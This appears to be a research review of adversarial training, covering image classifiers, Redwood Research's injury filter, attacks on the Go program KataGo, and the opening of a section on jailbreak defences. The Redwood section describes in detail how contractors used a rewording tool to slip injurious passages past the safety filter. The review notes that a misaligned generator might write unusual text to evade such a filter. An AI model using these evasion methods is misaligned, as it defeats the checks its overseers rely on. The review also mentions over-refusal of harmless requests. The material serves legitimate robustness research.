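One explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely on the wrong evidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change. People can't see these patterns, but training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

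Their best-known experiment used labels that look wrong. They made invisible changes to a photograph of a cat, for example, until a network classified it as a dog, and then labelled it "dog". A new network trained only on such images classified unaltered photographs well. The changes must therefore have contained something that helps to identify real dogs. In a second experiment, they built images that kept only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some resistance to attack.

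On this account, adversarial training changes which features a network uses, because relying on a fragile pattern leads to errors once an attacker can reverse it. Clean accuracy falls because the network gives up useful evidence. Two papers challenge how far this explanation extends. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful outside the kind of labelled training that Ilyas's team studied. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some attacks exploit blind spots in one network rather than predictive patterns.

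A rival explanation is that the weakness comes from how networks store features. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and activating one slightly activates others. If 100 unrelated features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the "dog" feature, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 raises "dog" by 1. Ordinary images rarely activate so many overlapping features together. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found a link between superposition and this weakness in very small networks, but was tentative about how much it explains in practice.

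In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues found that a small artificial network with room to keep its features separate resisted all 1,000 attacks. They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. Overlaps between features closely predicted the pattern of an attack when this layer had two dimensions for ten classes (a correlation of 0.89), but only weakly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). They conclude that such overlap, called superposition, is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and they leave the effect of adversarial training for later work.

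Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested that effect. Adversarial training made their small networks store fewer features, with about half as much overlap between features in the pair they compared. If the same happens in large classifiers, robust networks store fewer features and keep them further apart, and having fewer features lowers their accuracy on clean images. The evidence from a real image classifier is indirect. A tool for separating a network's activity into individual features worked better on the more robust versions, as it would if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that the altered images in the mislabelled-dog experiment could teach a new network useful features through the features' overlaps, without containing fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas's team described.

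Both explanations may be partly right, and either would allow adversarial training to change a network internally without making it recognise images the way people do. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the extent of that change by taking the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence and estimating in how many independent directions those images vary. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the number fell as robustness rose, but it was still about 250 in the most robust. They also started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with high confidence. The result nearly always still looked like noise to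 a person. It was sometimes a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only for the most robust networks.

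## The 2022 injury classifier

In August 2021, Redwood Research, a new nonprofit AI safety laboratory, set out to build a language model that would continue short passages of fiction without ever describing an injury. It aimed for far lower failure rates than image researchers had reached, on a problem where only people could judge whether the system had failed. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful system might cause. The team chose them because people can recognise an injury without special training and a fairly small model can learn the task.

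Redwood originally planned to train a classifier to recognise injuries and use it to reject unsafe continuations, then train the story generator itself to avoid them. Redwood would consider the first step a success if nobody could find a passage that gave the filtered system a noticeable chance of producing an injury, and it planned to offer a bounty to anyone who could. In September the best classifier still accepted the sentence "I dropped my baby as I ran." The team later dropped the second step, which would mainly have saved computation, and the published results cover only the filter.

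### Christiano's case for the project

In *Why I'm excited about Redwood Research's current project*, Paul Christiano explains how injuries in fiction relate to AI risk. Christiano, an alignment researcher, disclosed that he had proposed the project and was on Redwood's board. He sees two main sources of danger. An AI system may be so capable that people cannot tell its plan is terrible until they have carried it out. Or it may behave well while people can still correct it, and turn against them later.

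Adversarial training is one of the main proposed remedies for the second danger. Developers would run the system through many simulated situations in which it seemed to have a chance to do serious harm, and retrain it whenever it took the chance. This works only if the developers can recognise a harmful act, so it depends on solving the first problem.

The injury task is similar in that people can recognise the failure and the model should know enough about the world to avoid it, but ordinary training leaves mistakes on unusual inputs. Christiano wanted Redwood to get as many nines of reliability as it could, and suggested 10 to 30 instead of the four in 99.99%. Ten nines would mean one failure in ten billion, a rate far too low for random testing to confirm.

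He also pointed out a weakness in the comparison. The classifier would fail by accident, whereas the system he feared would wait for an opportunity. He thought this made the project perhaps half as useful, not a hundredth as useful.

### A generator behind a strict filter

The generator was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. The team trained it further on fan fiction (amateur stories about existing characters). They took the story files in alphabetical order and stopped early, so most of the stories they used were about the teenage spy Alex Rider. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* gives the number of Alex Rider stories as 4,300.

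Given three sentences of a story, the generator proposed a fourth. A separate classifier with 304 million parameters scored the passage for the risk of an injury. If the score was above a fixed threshold, the system discarded the proposed sentence and the generator tried again, up to 100 times.

A continuation counted as injurious if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. Anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut counted as an injury, as did illness and death. The first training set contained 166,210 labelled passages, about 10% of them injurious. When labellers were unsure, the team treated the passage as injurious in training.

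Ziegler and colleagues set the threshold to make the filter as cautious as possible without making the stories much worse. Raters compared filtered continuations with unfiltered ones, and the team chose the lowest threshold at which it could be confident that raters would prefer the filtered version at least 48% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The resulting thresholds were around 0.2%, so the filter could reject a sentence even when the classifier scored it as very probably harmless. The final system rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, yet raters preferred its output to unfiltered text 49.4% of the time.

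This caution accounts for nearly all of the system's reliability on ordinary stories. Without a filter, about 2.4% of the generator's continuations contained an injury. To test the filter, the team collected 100,033 new passages, of which labellers judged 2,447 injurious and 97,586 harmless. The baseline classifier, which had received no adversarial training, accepted two of the injurious passages and 74.5% of the harmless ones. Among the passages it accepted, the share with an injury was therefore

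$$\frac{2}{2+0.745\times 97{,}586}\;\approx\;0.0028\%.$$

The true figure for the complete system is slightly different, because the generator keeps producing continuations until the classifier accepts one. If only one in 20 continuations of a violent scene passes the filter, the system will make about 20 attempts at that scene, and each attempt is another chance for the classifier to miss an injury. To correct for this, Ziegler and colleagues generated 100 more continuations for each passage the classifier had accepted and measured what share of them it would also accept. They then weighted each passage by one divided by that share, so a passage from the violent scene would count 20 times. The corrected failure rate was 0.003%, about 800 times lower than without the filter. After all the adversarial training it was 0.002%, a difference well within the margin of error.

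Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, expected that a filter this strict would significantly harm performance on tasks that allow less freedom than story writing. He was agreeing with Daniel Filan, who pointed out in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that a story can continue in many equally good ways, whereas a Go player has to find particular moves to win.

### Three kinds of attack

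The team attacked the classifier in three ways, and retrained it on the results of each before starting the next. Labellers checked every example, and the training data included the ones they judged harmless.

| Attack | Training examples | Share judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People writing passages by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model | 12,514 | 21% |
| People rewriting passages with a word-substitution tool | 4,904 | 62% |

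For the first attack, contractors typed passages into a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a passage once its score fell below 5%, if they believed it described an injury. They could also write sentences the generator would almost never produce. This made their work easier and suited the project's purpose, because a misaligned generator might deliberately write something unusual to get past the filter.

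In the second attack, GPT-3 paraphrased each passage the contractors had written until the team had 5 to 10 versions that the classifier accepted. Labellers then checked whether each version still contained an injury, which is much quicker than writing a new passage.

In the third attack, contractors started with a passage that contained an injury and tried to disguise it. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the score. One recorded attack began with a passage whose speaker expected to search more than a hundred bodies in a building. The classifier scored it at 67%. The attacker changed the speaker's binoculars to a rifle and accepted other suggested words, and after eight minutes the score was 27%. Another set of replacements lowered it to 6.6%. Adding a clause about finding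 a survivor raised it to 11%, but further replacements brought it down to 0.6% nineteen minutes after the start.

Labellers confirmed injuries in only about 6,400 of the 18,910 examples from the three attacks. Each time the team added adversarial passages, it removed an equal number of ordinary ones, so that any improvement would come from better data rather than more data.

The team had less success with automatic attackers. A program can change a passage until the classifier accepts it, but somebody must then check that the injury is still there. A model that could do this checking reliably would be a better classifier than the one under attack. Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. They had a theoretical reason to expect little from this approach, because an attacker and a classifier that start from the same model have roughly the same knowledge,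 so the classifier should be able to learn to recognise any injury the attacker can produce. When Filan objected that such an attacker would still find useful passages for people to label, Ziegler conceded that the argument was overstated. OpenAI's later results with GPT-Red support Filan's objection, although the success of GPT-Red's attacks could be checked automatically.

### How much harder the classifier became to break

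For the final test, contractors attacked the baseline classifier and the three retrained versions without knowing which was which. To succeed, they now had to get below the strict threshold instead of 5%. The team divided the total time spent on each classifier by the number of successful attacks. A smaller experiment repeated the comparison without the tool.

| Average time to find a failure | Baseline classifier | After all adversarial training |
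|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (95% interval 12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier, but the tool offset most of that gain. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to break the trained classifier, only slightly longer than a contractor without it needed to break the untrained one. The tool made attackers 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast in this experiment. A smaller, informal trial had earlier suggested a tenfold speedup, but it involved one contractor, who found a single failure in three and a half hours without the tool.

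Some readers objected that doubling the time needed to find a failure falls far short of what a safety guarantee would need, and that the first doubling is probably the easiest. If each further round of training doubled the time again, which is optimistic, it would take about twelve more rounds before an attacker needed a year of full-time work to find a single failure.

The final classifier did better against old attacks than new ones, catching most of the passages that contractors had written to fool earlier versions. Passages that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start. Adversarial training had fixed some failures without creating many new ones, but contractors could still find plenty of unfixed failures.

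The failures may also have become milder. One researcher, who did not know which classifier each passage had fooled, rated ten passages per classifier for how severe and clear the injury was. Passages that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers scored somewhat lower. The worst passage for the baseline classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that somebody's father had died earlier.

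Ten passages from one group of contractors are weak evidence about the worst failure an attacker could find. A Redwood researcher using the same tool with different tactics got a much clearer injury past the filter in about an hour. The passage contained the words "His heart exploded, and he died instantly", followed by a rambling clause about camouflaged ships and espionage. The contractors had not explored this kind of passage, so the classifier had not trained on it.

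A labelling mistake also affects the measured times. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers of the test data could not answer "unsure", and many ambiguous passages counted as injuries. Pairs of labellers disagreed on about 10% of the adversarial passages, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones. If only clear injuries had counted, the contractors would presumably have needed longer to fool every classifier, and the ratio between the times might have differed.

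### Why the ordinary test could not show an improvement

On ordinary stories, the baseline classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries. The three retrained versions missed 3, 2 and 2. The small counts leave the true miss rate very uncertain. If λ is the number of misses one would expect in a test of this size, the 95% confidence interval for an observed count of two runs between the solutions of

$$1-e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda)=0.025 \qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-\lambda}\Big(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\Big)=0.025.$$

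The first equation gives λ = 0.24, the value at which two or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time. The second gives λ = 7.22, the value at which two or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both values by 2,447 puts the miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.30%, a thirtyfold range.

Not even a perfect classifier could have demonstrated an improvement on this test. Suppose adversarial training had left the miss rate at exactly 2 in 2,447. The chance of no misses at all would still have been

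$$\left(1-\frac{2}{2447}\right)^{2447}\approx e^{-2}\approx 14\%,$$

so a score of zero could easily have been luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting that training had halved the miss rate, the team would have needed two separate tests, each with about 56,000 injuries. At the natural rate of 2.4%, that means labelling some 2.3 million passages per test, 23 times as many as the team collected. By its own estimate, labelling 30,000 passages cost about $10,000, so each test would have cost roughly three quarters of a million dollars.

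The individual misses are no more informative. Both the baseline and the final classifier accepted a sentence about "remembering your past life", which implies that somebody once died. The baseline also missed a sentence revealing another character's death. The final classifier caught that one but missed a remark that somebody "didn't look so good last time I saw you". The researchers considered only the sentence revealing the character's death a clear injury, out of all the passages that any of the four classifiers missed. At such low rates, the result depends on how labellers interpret a few ambiguous sentences.

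Looser thresholds provide slightly better evidence, because the classifiers miss more injuries there and any difference between them should be easier to see. Ziegler and colleagues compared all four classifiers at 20 thresholds and found no meaningful difference. Adversarial training therefore probably did not improve performance on ordinary stories by much, though it could have had a modest effect at the strict threshold. Ziegler told Filan that the lack of improvement was unsurprising in hindsight. The contractors' passages were very different from ordinary fiction, so there was little reason to expect training on them to correct the classifiers' mistakes on ordinary stories.

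The ordinary test also didn't show how easy the system was to break. The team estimated that finding one failure of the baseline system by labelling random outputs would have cost about $10,000. A contractor using the tool could find one for about $8.

### The team's reassessment

Redwood soon concluded that its first public summary had been too positive. The team published a correction and new experiments, which made the result look weaker. Buck Shlegeris, talking with Ryan Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, later said that the project had gone "surprisingly badly" and that competition with Anthropic for staff had put pressure on Redwood to appear successful.

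In one of these experiments, a team member again searched for a blatant failure and found one in about 40 minutes. In the passage, a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, but the classifier put the probability of an injury at 0.10%, low enough for the filter to accept the passage. A reader then showed that GPT-3 recognised the injury when asked to go through the passage sentence by sentence. This suggests that a larger model would understand more of these passages, but it does not show that GPT-3 would be hard to fool, because the attacker had searched for a weakness in Redwood's classifier. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same time and tools against GPT-3.

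The team also found that the classifier had never properly learned its adversarial examples. At the usual 50% cut-off, it classified over 99% of held-out rewrites as harmless, although labellers had marked most of the rewrites in its training data as injurious. Training had apparently raised the scores of such passages just enough to cross the very strict threshold, without teaching the classifier that they described injuries. The team blamed the model's small size for how little it learned from about 6,000 examples.

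The contractors' examples were poorly suited to removing the worst failures. They were told to lower the classifier's score as much as possible while keeping an injury in the passage, and the easiest way was to make the injury ambiguous. In a typical example, one character remarked that a second had made something look easy, and only the context suggested that the second had been cutting a throat. The training data contained many passages like this and few in which somebody obviously died. The team thought it should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injuries they could get past the classifier.

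It also thought it should have retrained the classifier far more often. During the third attack, it updated the model only once while collecting nearly 5,000 examples, and many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. With small batches and frequent retraining, the classifier might have learned each trick quickly, so that the contractors had to look for others.

The most serious doubt was whether the classifier had become any better at recognising injuries. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from treating passages as suspicious when they showed signs of the contractors' rewriting, such as odd word choices. This would explain why the classifier improved against more rewrites of the same kind but not measurably on ordinary stories, and why researchers with different tactics could still get blatant injuries past it. It also improved against attackers without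 the tool, which suggests that it had learned more than the signs of tool-assisted rewrites, although its training data included handwritten attacks that may have had signs of their own. More rounds could have tested the team's suspicion, because once the classifier rejected everything that looked like an attack, contractors would have had to write passages that looked like ordinary fiction.

Ziegler also regretted the broad definition of an injury. He told Filan that the team should have trained the system to avoid a wide set of injuries, including doubtful cases, but tested it only on unmistakable ones. That would have provided a safety margin. Instead, the team counted the doubtful cases as failures in the test, which left no margin. The team also wanted future tasks on which a model could fail only by doing something skilled, because many of the classifier's mistakes came from not understanding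 the story.

Redwood thought its many poor choices could explain the outcome by themselves, so it did not call the project a demonstrated negative result. The team considered the results little evidence of what better execution on a more suitable task might achieve, but concluded that nobody should expect to get robustness easily while making many mistakes. This seems fair, since a classifier that has not learned its adversarial examples cannot show what would happen if it had. The project does show what a capable team achieved on its first serious attempt, and some of its problems, such as attackers repeating themselves, are likely to recur wherever people write the attacks.

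### Projects with more rounds, and later attempts

Other researchers had already trained language classifiers on attacks written by people. Ziegler and colleagues say the project closest to their own was an earlier one on offensive language, in which people tried to fool a classifier and the developers trained it on the attacks that worked. In most such projects, the task was hard enough for the model that people could easily keep finding failures without tools. The injury classifier was unusual because its failures became noticeably harder to find, so Redwood built the substitution tool.

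Eric Wallace, Adina Williams and colleagues tested the effect of many more rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2022). The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage. Over 20 rounds, people wrote statements intended to fool the latest version of the model, which was then trained on them. On a test set written by experts, these models made 26% fewer errors than models trained on statements written without trying to fool a model. This supports Redwood's view that frequent retraining produces better data. However, a 26% reduction is still far from eliminating failures, and the experiment used only a small set of passages, which made it easier for the attackers to cover the possibilities.

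Redwood did not try the injury task again. Fixing the main mistakes would have meant starting almost from scratch, so the team moved to simpler tasks on which a program could check for failures and experiments ran much faster. Anthropic later built filters, called constitutional classifiers, to stop its chatbots from answering dangerous requests. Shlegeris asked Ethan Perez whether Redwood's paper had helped with that work, and Perez said it had little or no influence.

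## Go programs that stayed beatable after three defences

Go avoids several obstacles that Redwood faced. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to judge whether the system failed, and a program can run thousands of attacks without human help. The best Go programs also play far better than any person, whereas the injury classifier often failed to understand the stories it read. But researchers kept finding simple ways to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, after it had trained on their earlier attacks.

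### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

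KataGo, created by David Wu, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate each side's chance of winning. It learns by playing games against itself, which is called *self-play*. Before each move, it also searches possible continuations. Each *visit* extends one line of play to a new position, which the network evaluates, so more visits make KataGo stronger but slower. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) estimate that KataGo's December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to outplay the best humans.

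### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a small network, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could feed any position into that network and read the output, but they did not use its parameters or gradients. Because an untrained attacker would have lost every game to a superhuman opponent, they started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions and more search as it improved.

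The first attacker worked by getting KataGo to pass too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule restricting when KataGo could pass stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program and got an attacker with a different strategy, now called the *cyclic attack*.

The attacker places a small, weak group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the weak group inside it, which a human player would find easy, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

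This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human player. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and it beats KataGo only by steering the game towards positions that KataGo evaluates wrongly.

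People can use the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would practically never lose. The attacker also beat two other superhuman programs it had never trained against, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

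Wu suggested a cause in a comment under *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack. KataGo's network was *convolutional*, meaning each layer combines information from neighbouring points. The network may have learned to judge a group's safety by passing liberty counts from stone to stone. Wu thought this shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so self-play would provide little pressure to learn a better method. When the stones formed a ring, the count could go all the way round and include the same liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that this was roughly what happened.

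### Why Go should favour the defender

Tseng and colleagues tested defences in Go because robustness seemed unusually easy to achieve there. An attacker must choose from at most 362 legal moves each turn, including the pass. Go is already a contest, so learning to resist a hostile opponent should not conflict with learning to play well, whereas robustness and ordinary performance seem to conflict in image classification. The defenders also had a clear target, since people can explain to a beginner both the cyclic attack and how to stop it.

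The researchers set two main standards. A robust program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an attacker that beats it should take a lot of compute. They then tested three defences with fully adaptive attacks, training new attackers against each defended program.

### Training on the positions that fooled it

KataGo's developer had already started on the first defence. From December 2022, the program began 0.08% of its self-play games from handmade positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions online. Wang and colleagues' original attacker won none of 50 games against the May 2023 network at just 32 visits. After they trained the attacker further against KataGo's defended networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

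Later networks had more than three times as much of this training. Tseng and colleagues report that the original attacker never beat the defended program, but that further training, using 8% as much computing as the defence, raised its win rate to 92%. The new strategy differed only slightly from the old one. They report the 92% figure without a visit count, and it probably reflects fairly light search. A cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

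The researchers also found an attack that did not use a ring. To encourage exploration, they started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy. In the resulting *gift attack*, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in a place where KataGo must capture one back at once. It cannot do so because the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The gift attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but became much less effective above about 1,000.

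In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, so its true win rate was below about 1.5% by the rule of three. The cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which builds a larger, more oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Pelrine copied its approach by hand and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

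The new training for this last attack took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100, a type of graphics processor), less than 1% of the computing used in KataGo's whole training run, which was nearly all ordinary self-play. Counting the earlier attackers it was built from, the attack used 9% as much computing as that run. The defence also used little computing. KataGo used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024, so if 0.3% of that went on games that started from cyclic positions, the defence took around 55 GPU-days. A defender willing to use much more computing might therefore have done better, which was one reason to try a more intensive method.

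### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once its results stopped improving, they froze it and trained the attacker to beat that version. They ran nine rounds, starting from a 2022 version of KataGo that had no training on cyclic positions.

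Every new version quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning over 95% of games at 256 visits. It rarely reached 100%, although each attacker followed a strategy that a human amateur could defeat. Each version could still beat all the earlier attackers.

The last attacker still won 59% of games against the final version at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, though it had trained against that version at no more than 512 visits. Like all the earlier attackers, it used a ring, this time around a very small inner group.

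This attacker had played every successive version of KataGo, an advantage an outsider would lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new attacker only against the final version. It also learned a cyclic attack, but it leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. KataGo could save its ring by capturing some of them, but it strengthens a connection instead and loses the whole ring. This attacker won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another separately trained attacker, which started from the finished original attacker, won 91% and 5% at the same settings.

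The defence weakened the program's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost about two thirds of its games to the undefended KataGo it came from, though it remained much stronger than any human.

The table shows how much computing power each round used. The last column gives the largest amount of search KataGo used in the attacker's training games, a rough measure of the attacker's progress.

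| Round | Training KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the attacker (GPU-days) | Most KataGo visits in attacker training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Tseng and colleagues spent 5,114 GPU-days on attackers and 282 on KataGo, so finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The ratio falls to about 15 without the ninth attacker, which no version of KataGo trained against.

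Someone who uses adversarial training has to supply the compute for both attack and defence, so the defender has less of an advantage than this ratio may suggest. KataGo could learn to resist an attack with little compute, but only after somebody had found it. An outside attacker needs to find just one attack that still works, and training the fresh attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the compute used for the final version and its training opponents. Finding attacks took so much compute that the defence was limited to nine rounds, several of them against attackers that the researchers had stopped training early.

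### A different kind of network

The third defence tested Wu's explanation that convolutional networks misjudge rings because they work from neighbour to neighbour. It replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small patches and lets each layer combine information from patches anywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play, without any cyclic positions. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

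The Go program built on a vision transformer was still vulnerable. The original attacker, which had trained only against convolutional networks, beat it in 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games against the program at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of all to carry out.

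The researchers built a small example of the error by hand. On an 11 × 11 board, in a position that Black should win, the transformer with 512 visits gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which was about right, so the error depended on the ring. With 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the original position correctly.

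Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never encounter the positions that would expose a mistake they share. With more self-play in this experiment, the transformer became stronger but also more vulnerable to the original attacker.

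### What improved and what did not

Both kinds of adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat when it searched deeply. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker won 97% of games against the undefended program after about 2,200 GPU-days of training, while the fresh attacker stalled at 4% against the final version after 1,401 GPU-days. KataGo was no harder to beat when it searched lightly. At 256 visits, the fresh attacker needed about 500 GPU-days to win 60% of games, fewer than the original attacker had needed against undefended KataGo.

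It is hard to say what more training would have achieved at 4,096 visits, because the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The ninth-round attacker's 42% at 65,536 visits shows that the final version still had weaknesses that deep search did not correct.

The defences did not teach KataGo what the attacks had in common. It learned to resist each variant it trained on but still lost to the next. The rings differed in size and position, and above all in the attacker's stones inside them. A person would hardly notice these differences, because the remedy is nearly always to capture the inner group in time, and someone who can beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat them all. The injury classifier had a similar problem with new kinds of rewritten passages, but it was a small model that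 had never properly learned its adversarial examples, whereas KataGo had learned its own very well.

Tseng and colleagues suggest several ways forward, none of which they tested. One is to find attacks with much less computation, so that a program can train on far more of them, for example by searching for harmful changes to a network's internal activity instead of complete attacks on the board. Another, set out in the conference version, is to develop training methods that generalise better from a small number of attacks, since current methods for Go do this poorly. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while somebody is attacking it.

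### A few flaws or an endless supply?

Wu takes a fairly optimistic view of the results. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, Wu notes that the fresh attacker and the one that beat the transformer both still used cyclic attacks, and doubts that the particular variant matters much. On this reading, KataGo has one major weakness, in how it evaluates rings, that shows up in many forms and that enough training might correct. Two months after KataGo began training on cyclic positions, Wu reported that its evaluations of many of them had changed dramatically and were still improving with each new network.

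Some other evidence fits this reading. The ninth-round attacker had never played KataGo's December 2023 network, which had gone through entirely separate adversarial training, but still beat it in 36% of games at 4,096 visits. The two defences had evidently left much the same weakness. The attacker trained directly against the December 2023 network built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because few variants still worked. Early versions of KataGo also had a stubborn weakness in a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, until training on positions from it fixed the problem. The new transformer had not trained on those positions, and lost a game to a professional who played that opening.

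The argument that these programs have an endless supply of errors begins with how long the known one has lasted. KataGo trained on cyclic positions for 17 months, and the separate experiment added nine rounds of training aimed at the problem, yet new attackers kept winning with rings. The passing trick and the gift attack also show that rings are not the only weakness. The first attacker learned the passing trick, and the gift attack appeared when Tseng and colleagues started an attacker from an earlier version, one of only a few starting points they tried.

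The ninth attacker beat every version of KataGo, including the ones that had seemed robust. If KataGo were running out of weaknesses, each new attacker should have needed more computing to reach the same win rate, and this had seemed to be happening in earlier rounds. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once KataGo searched even slightly. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck on poor strategies. Anyone who had stopped after the eighth round could easily have credited KataGo's defences for the failure of these weak attacks.

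The evidence best fits a small number of weaknesses, at least one of which has a great many variants. Wu is probably right that the surviving attacks share a cause, but that makes little practical difference to a defender as long as training corrects the variants one at a time. Nobody knows how many variants remain, or whether a network would eventually learn the general rule. The result also doesn't transfer directly to models with proxy goals, since nothing suggests that KataGo had learned any goal other than winning.

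### Newer networks and defences

A later defence did well against the original attacker but has not been tested against a new one. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built ResTNet, a network that alternates between convolutional and transformer layers. They played 30 games against the original cyclic attacker from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. ResTNet lost 23.9% of these games, compared with 70.4% for a similar network without transformer layers.

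That is a real improvement in handling rings, but it was measured against a fixed attack developed against KataGo two years earlier. Such a test can establish little about other attacks. For example, the original attacker beat Tseng's transformer in only 2.5% of full games, but an attacker trained specifically against the transformer won most of the time, even at far deeper search. Ju and colleagues leave other attacks to future work.

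KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, says the new networks play better and misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention cyclic attacks. A search found no tests of KataGo's 2025 and 2026 networks against newly trained attackers. The most recent network known to have been tested this way, from May 2024, lost more than half its games.

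## Language models trained against jailbreaks, under controlled attack

Adversarial training is harder for chatbots than for Go programs, because an attacker can write anything to a chatbot and it often takes judgement to tell whether the answer is harmful. In Go, an attacker has few possible moves and the result is clear. The trained defences that researchers published up to 2025 mostly failed once others attacked them harder. Two methods from 2026 leave fewer failures, but models trained with them also refuse many harmless requests.

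### Why text is harder than images

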